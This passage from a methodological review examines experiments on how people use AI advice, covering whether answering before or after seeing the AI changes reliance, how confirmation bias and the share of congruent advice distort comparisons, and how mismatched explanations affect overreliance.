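Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two procedures with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI gave a likelihood for every finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after giving provisional diagnoses. The AI offered no explanations, so the experiment shows only how the order of steps affects people's use of advice without explanations.

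The final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings in the one-step group and 89% in the two-step group. Most of this agreement required no action, because the AI flagged only 11% of findings and the form was already set to "no" for every finding. When the AI did flag a finding, radiologists reported it 71% of the time in the one-step group and 65% in the two-step group. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the difference on flagged findings was significant only at the lenient 0.1 threshold the researchers had chosen (p = 0.07). Both tests were one-sided.

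Comparing findings just below and just above 60% gives clearer evidence, because the AI's likelihood is almost the same for both but only the higher ones carry a flag. In the one-step group, radiologists reported 20% of the findings at 55–59% and 48% of those at 60–65%. In the two-step group, they reported 25% and 40%. The flag therefore made more difference to radiologists who saw it from the start.

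Radiologists in the two-step group revised only 70 of their 10,560 provisional assessments, and about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. They may have felt committed to their first answers, trusted their own expertise more than the AI, or not wanted to reopen a long form. The experiment can't separate these reasons.

The order also made little difference to accuracy, which was 91% in one step and 90% in two. On findings that experts usually agree about, the one-step group did slightly better when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and slightly worse when it was wrong (62% against 66%). This pattern would fit people following the AI more without judging it better, but with so few radiologists, the difference on wrong advice could easily be due to chance. Answering first did not appear to make the radiologists work longer, since the average time per image was 189 seconds in one step and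 191 in two.

### Four kinds of AI output in two orders

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, varied both the explanation and the order of steps. Their two experiments had 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, respectively. Nature Medicine published the work under a new title in August 2026. The preprint reports a gain of about 13% and a decline of about 21% as its two headline results for lay people. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, gives the same two figures in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, its account of the published article. The more detailed figures here are from the preprint.

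Each participant saw one of four kinds of output:

- the prediction and the model's confidence only
- a heat map of the regions that contributed to the prediction
- similar images with the same label as the prediction
- written reasons from GPT-4V, an LLM that can process images

A separate image model made the diagnosis. The researchers gave that diagnosis to the LLM, whether it was right or wrong, and told the LLM to explain the reasons for it.

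In four of the eight groups, the "human-first" ones, participants diagnosed each image alone and then again with the AI's output. In the other four, the "AI-first" ones, participants saw the output from the start and then reconsidered after it had disappeared. Having them reconsider gave both orders the same number of decisions, but AI-first participants made their final decision without the advice in view.

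Lay people judged whether each of 12 moles in images was a melanoma or harmless. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on ten and wrong on two. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of output. Only human-first participants answered before seeing the AI's output, so these changes apply only to the two-step procedure.

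| AI output | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The LLM's reasons produced the largest overall gain because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong: (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12 ≈ 7.7. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the bare prediction would be the better choice when the AI was right in fewer than about 58% of cases.

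The evidence that the LLM's reasons increased deference is weaker than the table suggests. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose 5.1 points more among people who read the reasons than among people who saw only the prediction when the AI was right (p = 0.183), and fell 6.2 points more when it was wrong (p = 0.108). Neither difference is significant on its own. Greater deference should raise accuracy when the advice is right and lower it when the advice is wrong, so we can add the two differences. Their sum, 11.3 points, is significant (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6).

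Xu and colleagues had no placebo group, so they can't tell how much of this came from the content of the reasons. The LLM's output contained more text than the bare prediction. Its instructions also told it to list only criteria it was certain of, which the researchers acknowledge may have made it sound confident. One result suggests that style mattered. When the AI was right but three dermatologists had rated the explanation poor, lay people gained about 9 points more from the LLM's text than from similar images and about 11 points more than from heat maps. But the researchers didn't assign poor explanations to images at random, so the images that received them may have differed in other ways.

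### Did expertise protect the physicians?

The physicians had a harder task. They entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images of diseased skin, and the AI was right on about 9.5 of the 12. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time. AI output raised this by 21.5 points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with the bare prediction, 21.6 with heat maps, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with the LLM's reasons. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News report on the published article, Zewe writes that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, though, the 8.1-point difference between the bare prediction and the LLM's reasons was not significant (95% confidence interval from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction to 4.4 in favour of the reasons).

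When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whichever kind of output they saw. The researchers interpret this as resilience, but accuracy that starts at 11.5% could not fall much further. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also show no change in accuracy. To test whether physicians resisted the AI's errors, one would have to count how often they adopted its wrong diagnoses.

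A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task gives better evidence that expertise helps. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). But physicians and students differ in more than medical knowledge, and researchers cannot assign expertise at random.

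### Did seeing the AI first make people more deferential?

The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either experiment. Human-first lay people ended up 0.5 points more accurate than AI-first lay people (p = 0.650), and human-first physicians ended up 2.0 points less accurate than AI-first physicians (p = 0.572). AI-first participants did much better in the first round, when only they had advice.

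The share of deferential lay people was 7 to 10 points higher after adjustment with the AI first for all four kinds of output, but none of these differences was significant (p from 0.067 to 0.170). Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with the LLM's reasons, but it fell to 12 points after adjustment and was not significant (p = 0.150). The preprint's abstract nevertheless states that showing AI suggestions first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, and Columbia DBMI and Zewe describe greater deference as a finding. The claim may well be true for lay people, since all four differences are positive and similar in size. One test of all four groups together would have been more informative than four separate tests.

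The analysis has two further problems. First, the researchers adjusted for decision time and for the trust in the AI that people reported after the last case. The order of steps may have changed both, so the adjustment could hide or distort the order's effect. Second, each lay person saw only two wrong recommendations, and anyone who got both cases wrong counted as deferential, even if she would have made the same mistakes alone. Because this definition partly selects for weak performance, it is less surprising that deferential lay people had lower unaided accuracy than the rest (65.8% against 72.5%).

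### When answering first increased overreliance

Many designers recommend the two-step procedure to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that it reduced overreliance compared with a one-step procedure that included explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues reported the opposite in *Not All Trust is the Same* (March 2026).

In one experiment, 298 people recruited online were asked to imagine working in a student support office. They saw grades and background data for 15 students and judged whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave the wrong answer for four of the students. Participants were randomly assigned to four groups, which made each judgment in one step or two, with or without an explanation. The explanation listed the three features that best fitted the prediction and highlighted them in the data.

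The odds of accepting a wrong recommendation were about 1.6 times as high with the two-step procedure as with the one-step procedure (p = 0.001). Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance, and their effect did not differ significantly between the two procedures. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two-step group contained more people who shared the AI's mistakes. But every participant saw the same four AI errors, and other errors might have given a different result.

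Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a first answer were more open to the AI's suggestion afterwards. The two-step group did take longer, an average of 16.4 minutes against 13.8. People who answer first can also see how often the AI agrees with them, which may make it look reliable. When the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer 35% of the time, compared with about 5% for the veterinary radiologists. If experts keep their first answers and lay people give theirs up easily, the same procedure could have opposite effects in the two groups. The tasks and AI systems also differed, so this is a guess.

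Trust ratings showed a different pattern. The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Without explanation | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 3.25 | 3.09 | −0.16 |
| Two steps | 3.20 | 3.34 | +0.14 |

Trust ratings were 0.14 higher with explanations in the two-step procedure but 0.16 lower in the other. The 0.30 gap between these differences was statistically significant. Judging by the spread of the ratings, neither difference on its own is clearly distinguishable from chance, so the evidence that the procedure mattered is stronger than the evidence that explanations raised trust in one procedure or lowered it in the other. A study with only one procedure could not have found this. Higher trust also didn't mean that people used the advice better.

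### Randomising the procedure

The three experiments do not agree on what answering first does. Among radiologists it reduced agreement with the AI, among people judging student records it increased overreliance, and in dermatology it made no detectable difference to final accuracy. Researchers therefore can't choose one procedure and assume that the effect of an explanation would be the same in the other. Where they can afford it, they should assign the procedure at random along with the explanation, as Spillner and colleagues did:

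| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One step | B₁ | E₁ |
| Two steps | B₂ | E₂ |

If each symbol stands for the share of wrong advice that a group accepts, E₁ − B₁ is the explanation's effect on overreliance when people see everything at once, and E₂ − B₂ is its effect when they answer first. The difference between these two effects shows whether the explanation's effect depends on the procedure. If the groups are the same size and their responses vary by similar amounts, the standard error of this difference is twice that of the explanation's average effect across the two procedures, so estimating the difference equally precisely takes about four times as many people.

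The two-step groups can also serve as the comparison without AI, because their initial judgements show how people answer on their own. These judgements may be slightly worse than those of people who expect no help, since people expecting advice may try less hard. They may also improve during the experiment if people learn from the AI's earlier answers or explanations. A separate group without AI avoids both problems.

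The design of the form can also affect people's final answers. If the initial answer stays filled in, people can keep it without effort, while an empty field makes them decide again. Researchers should use the same form with and without explanations and describe it in their report. If they can test only one procedure, it makes sense to choose the one people will use in practice, and to add a group without AI if that procedure has only one step. They can also ask each person for an initial judgement on a random selection of cases. Comparing these with the rest shows how answering first changes people's use of advice, although people may start answering first in their heads on the other cases too.

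## How does confirmation bias distort the comparison, and how can a design control it?

If participants record a judgement before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can classify the advice as congruent (it agrees with that judgement) or incongruent (it doesn't). People often treat the two kinds differently, and an explanation may increase the influence of one while reducing that of the other. A study that averages over both can then miss these effects because they cancel out, or find an effect that depends mostly on which cases the researchers chose.

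### Four ways to end up with the AI's answer

Suppose a dermatologist and an AI both diagnose melanoma in a mole that is harmless. There are several possible reasons why her final answer matches the AI's:

- **Confirmation bias.** She suspected melanoma from the start and accepted the AI's weak reasons because they supported her. She would have found fault with equally weak reasons for the opposite diagnosis.
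- **Automation bias.** She first thought the mole was harmless, but took the AI's answer as a substitute for examining it carefully.
- **Anchoring.** She wrote down "melanoma" first and would have stayed close to that answer whatever the AI said.
- **Coincidental agreement.** An irregular patch misled both her and the model, and she would have made the same diagnosis without AI.

One matching answer can't distinguish between these possibilities, but a series of numerical estimates can. Each possibility would produce a different pattern in the weight of advice (w), which is how far a person moves from their initial estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

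Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. The AI estimates 50% on one occasion and 80% on another. Let w be the weight she gives the AI's estimate when she revises her own. If she is anchored on her own estimate, w might be 0.2 both times, and she ends up at 42% and 48%. With strong automation bias, w is close to 1, and she ends up near 50% and 80%. If she ignores the AI, w is 0, and any match between their estimates is a coincidence. Confirmation bias makes w larger for advice that fits her first estimate. It might be 0.6 when the AI estimates 50% and 0.2 when it estimates 80%, so she ends up at 46% and 48%.

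Giving more credit to congruent advice can also be reasonable. Suppose a person is right on 70% of yes/no questions, the AI is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. When they agree, their shared answer is right 90% of the time. When they disagree, the AI is right only 63% of the time. Favouring congruent advice is a bias only if the person does so more than the evidence justifies, for example because she forgets that the AI may share her blind spots.

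### What random assignment does and doesn't solve

Random assignment gives the groups with and without explanations similar beliefs on average. If both groups also see the same cases and the same advice, the advice will agree with people's beliefs about equally often in each. Confirmation bias therefore rarely confounds the simple difference between the groups. It could in a study like the radiology experiment, where the prompts changed the AI's diagnoses as well as its explanations, because the advice may agree with people's beliefs more often in one group than in the other.

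The more common problem is that the effect of explanations depends on whether the advice agrees with people's existing beliefs. In the invented example below, explanations make people more likely to accept wrong advice that agrees with their beliefs and less likely to accept wrong advice that conflicts with them.

| Wrong advice accepted | Recommendation only | With explanation | Change in points |
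|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent cases | 80% | 90% | +10 |
| Incongruent cases | 40% | 30% | −10 |
| All cases, if 50% are congruent | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| All cases, if 80% are congruent | 72% | 78% | +6 |

If c is the share of cases that are congruent, the average effect is 10c − 10(1 − c), or 20c − 10 points. If 20% of cases are congruent, the average effect is −6 points. Three research teams whose studies have different shares of congruent cases could therefore use the same explanations with similar people and correctly report, for their own cases, that explanations increase overreliance, reduce it or make no difference.

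Researchers often determine, without noticing, how much of the AI's wrong advice is congruent, meaning that it matches the person's own answer. On a yes/no question, wrong advice is congruent exactly when the person is also wrong. If the AI's errors in a study are on cases that also mislead 80% of people, 80% of the wrong advice will be congruent. The share is much lower if most people would answer those cases correctly on their own.

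Confirmation bias can also mislead researchers who treat agreement as reliance. Suppose an AI makes 100 wrong recommendations, 80 of which match people's initial answers. Without explanations, people accept 72 of the 100, keeping a wrong answer in 64 cases and giving up a right one in 8. With explanations, they accept 78, keeping a wrong answer in 72 cases and giving up a right one in 6. Measured by agreement, overreliance has risen, even though the AI led people to give up fewer right answers.

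The explanation still does harm, because without it some people would have dropped the mistake they shared with the AI. But this harm needs a different remedy, such as asking people to consider an alternative when the AI agrees with them. Relative self-reliance leaves out shared mistakes, so it wouldn't measure this harm, and it would rise from 60% to 70%.

### Police officers and psychologists

*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) varied both whether the AI agreed with officers' professional judgement and whether it explained its recommendation. The researchers presented 124 Dutch police officers with up to three imagined crimes: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, officers chose one of two locations from which to help close off the area, and a mock AI recommended one of them. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand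 to learn which location would fit their professional judgement. For each crime, they then randomised whether the AI recommended that location or the other, and whether it gave a reason.

Officers trusted and followed the AI more when it recommended the location that fitted their judgement. Explanations had no detectable effect on trust, perhaps because of what they contained. For the robbery, the AI justified the expected location, near a motorway, by saying that "suspects of robberies often flee via the highway". Officers had said much the same in interviews, so this reason gave them little new information. For the unexpected location, the AI said that suspects could not then escape into the neighbouring town. This argument was new, but one short sentence without evidence is unlikely to outweigh years of experience. The study could also have missed a modest effect, because the officers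 completed 294 scenarios, or about 74 for each combination of congruence and explanation.

The officers' choices are weaker evidence of confirmation bias than their trust ratings, because Selten and colleagues did not record which location each officer would have chosen alone. If 75% preferred the location near the motorway and everyone ignored the AI, officers would still appear to follow 75% of its congruent recommendations and 25% of its incongruent ones. A group that received no recommendation could have shown how often officers chose each location unaided, but the researchers left it out of the analysis because it did not help test any of their hypotheses. The trust ratings concern the advice itself, but because neither location counted as correct, the experiment cannot show whether the officers were biased or sensibly doubted poor advice.

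In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) compared a mock AI's assessment of a patient with the first diagnoses of mental health professionals and psychology students who had read about the patient. Participants trusted the AI more, and were more inclined to accept its recommendation, when it matched their initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were also more sceptical when the AI disagreed with them. But the study measured acceptance by asking people how likely they were to accept the recommendation, which may differ from what they would do with a patient.

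Neither experiment shows that explanations strengthen the preference for congruent advice. Wysocki and colleagues come closer with a study in which participants decided whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) reports that these participants used the AI's explanations to justify their first decisions and kept those decisions when the explanations contradicted them.

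### Twenty-eight pathology experts

Rosbach and colleagues studied false confirmation, in which wrong AI advice reinforces a person's own mistake. They took the term from Rosenbacke, who found that physicians assessing ear infections almost never revised a wrong decision after the AI confirmed it. Such cases made up two-thirds of all errors in Rosenbacke's study, though some of the physicians would presumably have made the same errors without AI.

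Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate. The AI was a real model that detected cells very accurately on about half the images and made many errors on the others. Its estimate always came with an explanation, which showed a typical example of each cell type and let experts display coloured dots on the cells the AI had detected. The experiment therefore shows how experts treat explained advice, but it cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the estimate.

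The first analysis covered final estimates that were more than five percentage points off and erred in the same direction as both the first estimate and the AI's. For each additional point between the first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the AI's. An expert who always moved 39% of the way towards the AI's estimate, however far away it was, would produce the same figure, so it doesn't establish a preference for advice close to one's own view. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed weight could explain the result.

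They therefore estimated the weights separately for advice within 15 points of the first estimate and advice further away. For close advice, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's own estimate had a weight of 0.25. For distant advice, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Experts were also more confident after close advice, averaging 3.87 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24 after distant advice.

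Confirmation bias predicts this pattern, but the two sets of cases are not quite comparable. For close advice, the researchers kept only cases in which the AI and the expert's first and final estimates were all wrong in the same direction. They did not apply this rule to distant advice, where the AI could be right. Because the rule depends partly on the final estimate, it could have made the AI look more influential when its advice was close.

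The two-week gap creates another problem, because experts may give a slightly different estimate the second time even without AI. Rosbach and colleagues also measured reliance with this score:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

Suppose an expert ignores the AI and happens to estimate 45%, when two weeks earlier she estimated 40%. Her score is 5 ÷ (3 + 5), or 0.63, if the AI's estimate was 42%, but 5 ÷ (35 + 5), or 0.13, if it was 80%. Random variation can therefore look like greater reliance on close advice. The actual averages were 0.55 for close advice and 0.49 for distant advice, a difference small enough for random variation to matter.

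Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. With the countdown, the figure from the first analysis fell from 0.65 to 0.56, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as weaker confirmation bias. The drop could equally mean that experts moved 44% of the way towards any advice when hurried, compared with 35% without the countdown. Their average reliance score did rise under time pressure, from 0.49 to 0.55.

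### Advice that confirms or contradicts on purpose

The clearest way to study congruence is to let people answer first and then randomize whether the AI agrees. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) did this with 81 people in a self-diagnosis experiment, *What's the Difference?*. Participants read eight descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation with two or three sentences of reasons and chose again. The recommendation confirmed their first choice in four cases and contradicted it in the other four. The study's main comparison was between a human-like and a machine-like voice, and it found no detectable difference.

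| | AI confirmed | AI contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Changed diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time for final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

In the study by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, people adopted the AI's diagnosis in nearly half of all disagreements, so they were not generally dismissing contrary advice. The researchers acknowledge that automation bias alone could explain how often people changed their diagnosis. They base their case for confirmation bias mainly on people's confidence, which rose a lot after agreement but barely fell after disagreement.

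That average combines two groups of responses. When people kept their diagnosis despite the AI, their confidence fell by 0.36. When they switched, they were 0.24 more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. Careful reasoning can produce a similar average. In the earlier yes/no example, a person who is 70% sure should become 90% sure if the AI agrees. If it disagrees, she should switch and be 63% sure of her new answer, so her confidence rises by 20 points in one case and falls by only 7 in the other. The people who kept their diagnosis are better evidence of bias, because their confidence fell by much less than agreement usually raised it. But some of them may have doubted the AI's accuracy.

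The experiment had no correct answers, so it cannot show whether congruent advice entrenched mistakes. All the advice came with reasons, as in the pathology experiment. Selten and colleagues varied whether the AI gave reasons, but did not record initial judgements. So none of the three experiments can show whether explanations have opposite effects on congruent and incongruent advice, as they do in the invented example.

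In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied real trivia competitions in which teams of experienced players answered first and then saw answers and explanations from two AI systems. Teams that were wrong failed to adopt an available correct AI answer 3.9% of the time overall, but 64.5% of the time when the other AI system repeated their mistake. Gor and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, but two of the three answers agreed in these cases, so keeping the team's answer may have been reasonable. Questions on which a team and an AI make the same mistake are probably also harder than most. The researchers warn that their observational design cannot establish causes.

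### Does believing an explained prediction count?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) uses the term confirmation bias more broadly, for people's tendency to believe a model's incorrect predictions when they are shown with explanations. The study tested four methods for explaining how a model classifies images. In one task, people saw a bird photograph and an explanation of the model's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. With heat maps from a method called GradCAM, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. With the other three methods, they believed between 53.6% and 62.8% of the incorrect predictions.

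"Overtrust" would describe Kim and colleagues' result better than "confirmation bias". Most participants knew little about bird species, and the researchers hid the species names, so participants had few beliefs for the explanation to confirm. Arguably, the prediction itself could become the belief, and people could then search the heat map for evidence in its favour. That would be a form of confirmation bias, but a general habit of saying yes would produce the same answers. The task also doesn't show that explanations caused the belief, since every participant saw one. The researchers left out a group without explanations because, with the names hidden, that group would have had nothing relevant to judge.

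Their second task deals with the habit of saying yes. People saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Someone who finds every explanation equally convincing has to guess, and will be right about 25% of the time. With GradCAM, people chose correctly on 71.2% of the bird photographs that the model had classified correctly, but on only 26.4% of those it had got wrong, so the explanations gave them almost no help when the model was wrong. The drawback is that few real systems ask users to choose between four explained predictions.

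### Recording beliefs or assigning agreement

The simplest control is to record each participant's initial judgement of each case, then report the explanation's effect separately for advice that agrees with that judgement and advice that disagrees with it. This shows whether the effect changes direction between the two, and readers can recalculate the average effect using the share of agreeing advice they expect in practice.

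The extra step takes time and may change how people use the advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged pairs of faces. Delaying the AI's advice and showing it selectively, for example only when it disagreed with the person, reduced overreliance, but people also ignored correct advice more often.

Researchers can also randomly assign whether the advice matches a participant's choice, as Röthlingshöfer and colleagues did. They wrote one explanation for each possible diagnosis, so the same explanation confirmed one participant's choice and contradicted another's. This prevents a common flaw, in which matching advice comes with better reasons. If researchers also randomize whether participants see the explanation, they can estimate its effect for both kinds of advice.

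The main drawback of randomizing whether the AI agrees with participants is that its advice becomes less realistic. On yes/no questions, an AI that agrees with a random half of people's answers is right only half the time, however skilled the people are. Participants who notice this should ignore its advice. The researchers also have to script the advice and tell participants afterwards that they did so.

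Some comparisons remain unfair even when congruence is randomized. Wrong advice can agree with a person only when she is wrong, and on a yes/no question it can disagree with her only when she is right. The two kinds of wrong advice therefore involve different cases and often different people. A researcher can compare decisions with and without explanations within each kind, but should not attribute the difference between the two kinds to congruence alone.

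A more realistic alternative is to use the AI's real errors and choose cases by how often people make the same mistake unaided. This requires a pilot study, and it controls how often the advice agrees with people's own judgments on average, but not for each person.

### Hiding what people have beliefs about

If participants can't tell what the features or answers mean, their beliefs about them can't influence the result. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) asked 242 people whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Each description gave only an age and a level of education, and a simulated AI highlighted the one that supposedly mattered most. One group saw the names of these features, while the other saw only "feature A" and "feature B". People agreed with the AI 54.3% of the time when they saw the names and 70.6% when they didn't.

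Chen and colleagues plausibly conclude that people tend to rely on AI when they have no strong intuitions about the task, but the gap also depends on the mix of cases. The researchers designed half of the predictions to contradict most people's expectations, such as a low income for someone with a master's degree. They separately analysed the 70 participants who held the expected beliefs, for instance that education matters more than age. These participants agreed with about 87% of the predictions that fitted their beliefs and 24% of those that didn't. At those rates, they would have agreed with the AI at least as often as the people who saw no names if at least three-quarters of the predictions had fitted their beliefs.

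The same experiment gives the best evidence here that the fit between reasons and beliefs matters. For some descriptions, the AI made the expected prediction but gave either a fitting or an odd reason. For example, it might predict a high income for a young person with a master's degree and highlight either the education (fitting) or the age (odd). People who held the expected beliefs agreed with 90.7% of these predictions when the reason fitted and 83.6% when it didn't (p = 0.017). The predictions were the same, so the seven-point difference must come from the reasons. But all participants saw a reason, so the experiment cannot show whether fitting reasons raised agreement or odd ones lowered it.

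Agreement fell much further, to between 22% and 25%, when the prediction itself was unexpected. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this drop as an effect of explanations, because people could have ignored the highlighting and still rejected an unexpected prediction.

A serious drawback of hiding names is that it also removes knowledge people need to spot errors. Chen and colleagues argue formally that an explanation derived only from the model cannot help people detect its errors any better than the prediction alone, unless they have some relevant intuition about the task. They illustrate this with an alien who understands no human language. If the model highlights "basketball" in an article it has classified as sport, the alien learns that the model links the word to that category, but not whether the link makes sense.

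Researchers can see how people use this knowledge by asking them to think aloud. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), a study of 26 people, found that participants overrode the AI because they had a strong view of the right answer, thought the AI had used a feature badly, or suspected that the case was beyond its abilities. The first two reasons depend directly on knowing what the features and answers mean. An experiment that hides the names can therefore measure how people respond to an explanation they cannot check, but it will underestimate how much explanations help people who know the subject.

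### Including models that defy expectations

Another option is to keep the task meaningful and add a model that often behaves in ways people don't expect. This is especially useful when participants have to predict a model's answers. If the model usually gives the sensible answer, people can predict it well by answering the question themselves, without learning anything from the explanation.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, used questions about short texts to study belief bias, the tendency to judge a statement by how believable it is instead of by its logic. One of their two models usually answered well. The other followed a strange rule, answering with the first place in the text where the question's last word appeared. Participants predicted the models' answers either without explanations or with words highlighted by one of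 two methods, gradients or integrated gradients.

| Model answers predicted correctly | No explanation | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Model with the strange rule | 16% | 69% | 58% |

Both methods helped with both models, but integrated gradients did better on the good model and gradients did better on the strange one. Testing only the good model would have led researchers to choose the wrong method for recognising unexpected behaviour. Without explanations, participants who saw the strange model gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time, three times as often as they gave the model's answer, apparently because they were still relying on their own idea of a sensible answer.

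In a second task, people used the highlighted words to decide which of two models was better, and the ranking also depended on the models. When one model was good and the other followed the strange rule, people chose correctly 89% of the time with gradients and 95% with integrated gradients, a difference that could be due to chance. When the weaker model was mediocre instead, accuracy was 85% with gradients but only 52% with integrated gradients, about the same as guessing.

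Such models make a good stress test, but the results don't show how often explanations would help with an ordinary system. A very odd model may also make participants distrust even its correct answers. Researchers should therefore report each model's results separately rather than averaging them. González and colleagues also suggest invented settings, such as advice for aliens, where nobody has prior beliefs. As with hidden names, the drawback is that people can't use what they know.

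### When initial judgements are no longer independent

Even when people record an initial judgement for every case, explanations shown on earlier cases can change their judgements on later ones. In the experiment by González and colleagues, people with explanations became better at predicting the model's outputs after about 15 examples, while people without them did not improve. Vicente et al. (2025) found that people who had classified tissue samples with AI advice that was systematically wrong on some cases continued to make more errors on such cases after the AI was gone. This carry-over came from advice, but an explanation that highlights which features to look for could plausibly have a similar effect.

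This makes it risky to split the results by congruence. Suppose two groups each see 100 wrong recommendations. The group with explanations has learned from earlier cases to look for the same misleading feature as the AI. On 20 of the 100 cases, its members make the AI's mistake before seeing the advice, while the other group starts out right. Each group ends up accepting 12 of those 20 recommendations, and the two groups behave identically on the other 80.

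| Wrong advice accepted | Recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent cases | 36 of 40 (90%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Incongruent cases | 24 of 60 (40%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All cases | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Explanations appear to reduce overreliance by ten points for both congruent and incongruent advice, yet the two groups made the same number of mistakes. The apparent benefit arises because 20 cases moved from the incongruent row to the congruent row. People followed wrong advice in these cases less often than in the other congruent cases, but more often than in the other incongruent ones, so moving them lowered both percentages.

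Researchers can avoid this by measuring beliefs before anyone sees an explanation. Chen, Feng and colleagues asked people in advance which feature mattered more and how each was related to income. Rosbach and colleagues collected all first estimates before showing any AI output, but people then had to judge every case twice, and their first estimates were two weeks old. Researchers can also use a separate group without AI to find out how often people make each of the AI's mistakes, then sort the cases by that figure. Every case then stays in the same category for both groups, but the category reflects what people typically believe, which may differ from what a particular participant believes.

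If researchers have only the judgements recorded during the experiment, they should check whether the two groups' initial answers diverge over time. If they do, the overall comparison between the groups is still fair, but the separate comparisons for congruent and incongruent advice are not. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that a warning reduces the bias people pick up from an AI. A study could give such a warning to both groups, but it would then measure the effect of explanations on people who have already been warned.

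## What happens when the explanation does not fit the model, the case or the user?

Even when researchers know what participants believed beforehand, an explanation's effect depends on its quality. "Explanation mismatch" has no agreed meaning, and two studies of "incorrect explanations" may be about different faults. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) divide the faults into those of the system, such as an explanation that misreports the model, and those that arise when a user interprets the explanation. They argue that several faults often occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the harm.

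### Five kinds of mismatch

The AI discussed earlier predicts melanoma because of a ruler in the photograph. Most rulers in its training photographs lay next to melanomas. An explanation of this prediction can go wrong in at least five ways.

| Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| It misreports what the model used | The text lists an irregular colour pattern, but the ruler tipped the prediction |
| It misstates the facts of the case | The text describes a ragged border, but the border is smooth |
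| It is faulty although the advice is right, or sound although the advice is wrong | The mole is a melanoma, but the text describes a harmless mole; or the mole is harmless, but really has the worrying features in the text |
| It violates what the user expects a proper reason to be | A heat map highlights the ruler, which is not a medical reason |
| Its form exceeds the user's knowledge | A patient reads "atypical pigment network" and can't tell whether the photograph shows one |

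An explanation can fail in one of these ways but not the others. The text about the colour pattern may describe the mole correctly and seem reasonable to a dermatologist, so only a test of the model would reveal that the text is unfaithful. The heat map over the ruler is faithful to the model, and it is useful because it violates the dermatologist's expectations.

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) use three narrower terms. An explanation is coherent if the features it lists belong to the recommended answer, factually correct if they describe the true answer, and pertinent if they are visible in the image. An explanation could meet all three criteria and still be unfaithful, for example by leaving out the ruler.

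### How the mix of explanations changes the result

In a hypothetical experiment, people accept wrong advice 60% of the time without an explanation, 50% of the time with an explanation that exposes the flaw, and 75% of the time with plausible text that hides it.

| Explanations in the study | Wrong advice accepted | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | |
| 40% expose the flaw, 60% hide it | 65% | +5 points |
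| 80% expose the flaw, 20% hide it | 55% | −5 points |

If e is the share of explanations that expose the flaw, people accept 75 − 25e percent of the wrong advice. Explanations have no effect when e is 0.6, do harm when it is lower and help when it is higher. As with the share of congruent advice, studies with different mixes of explanations can get different results and all be correct.

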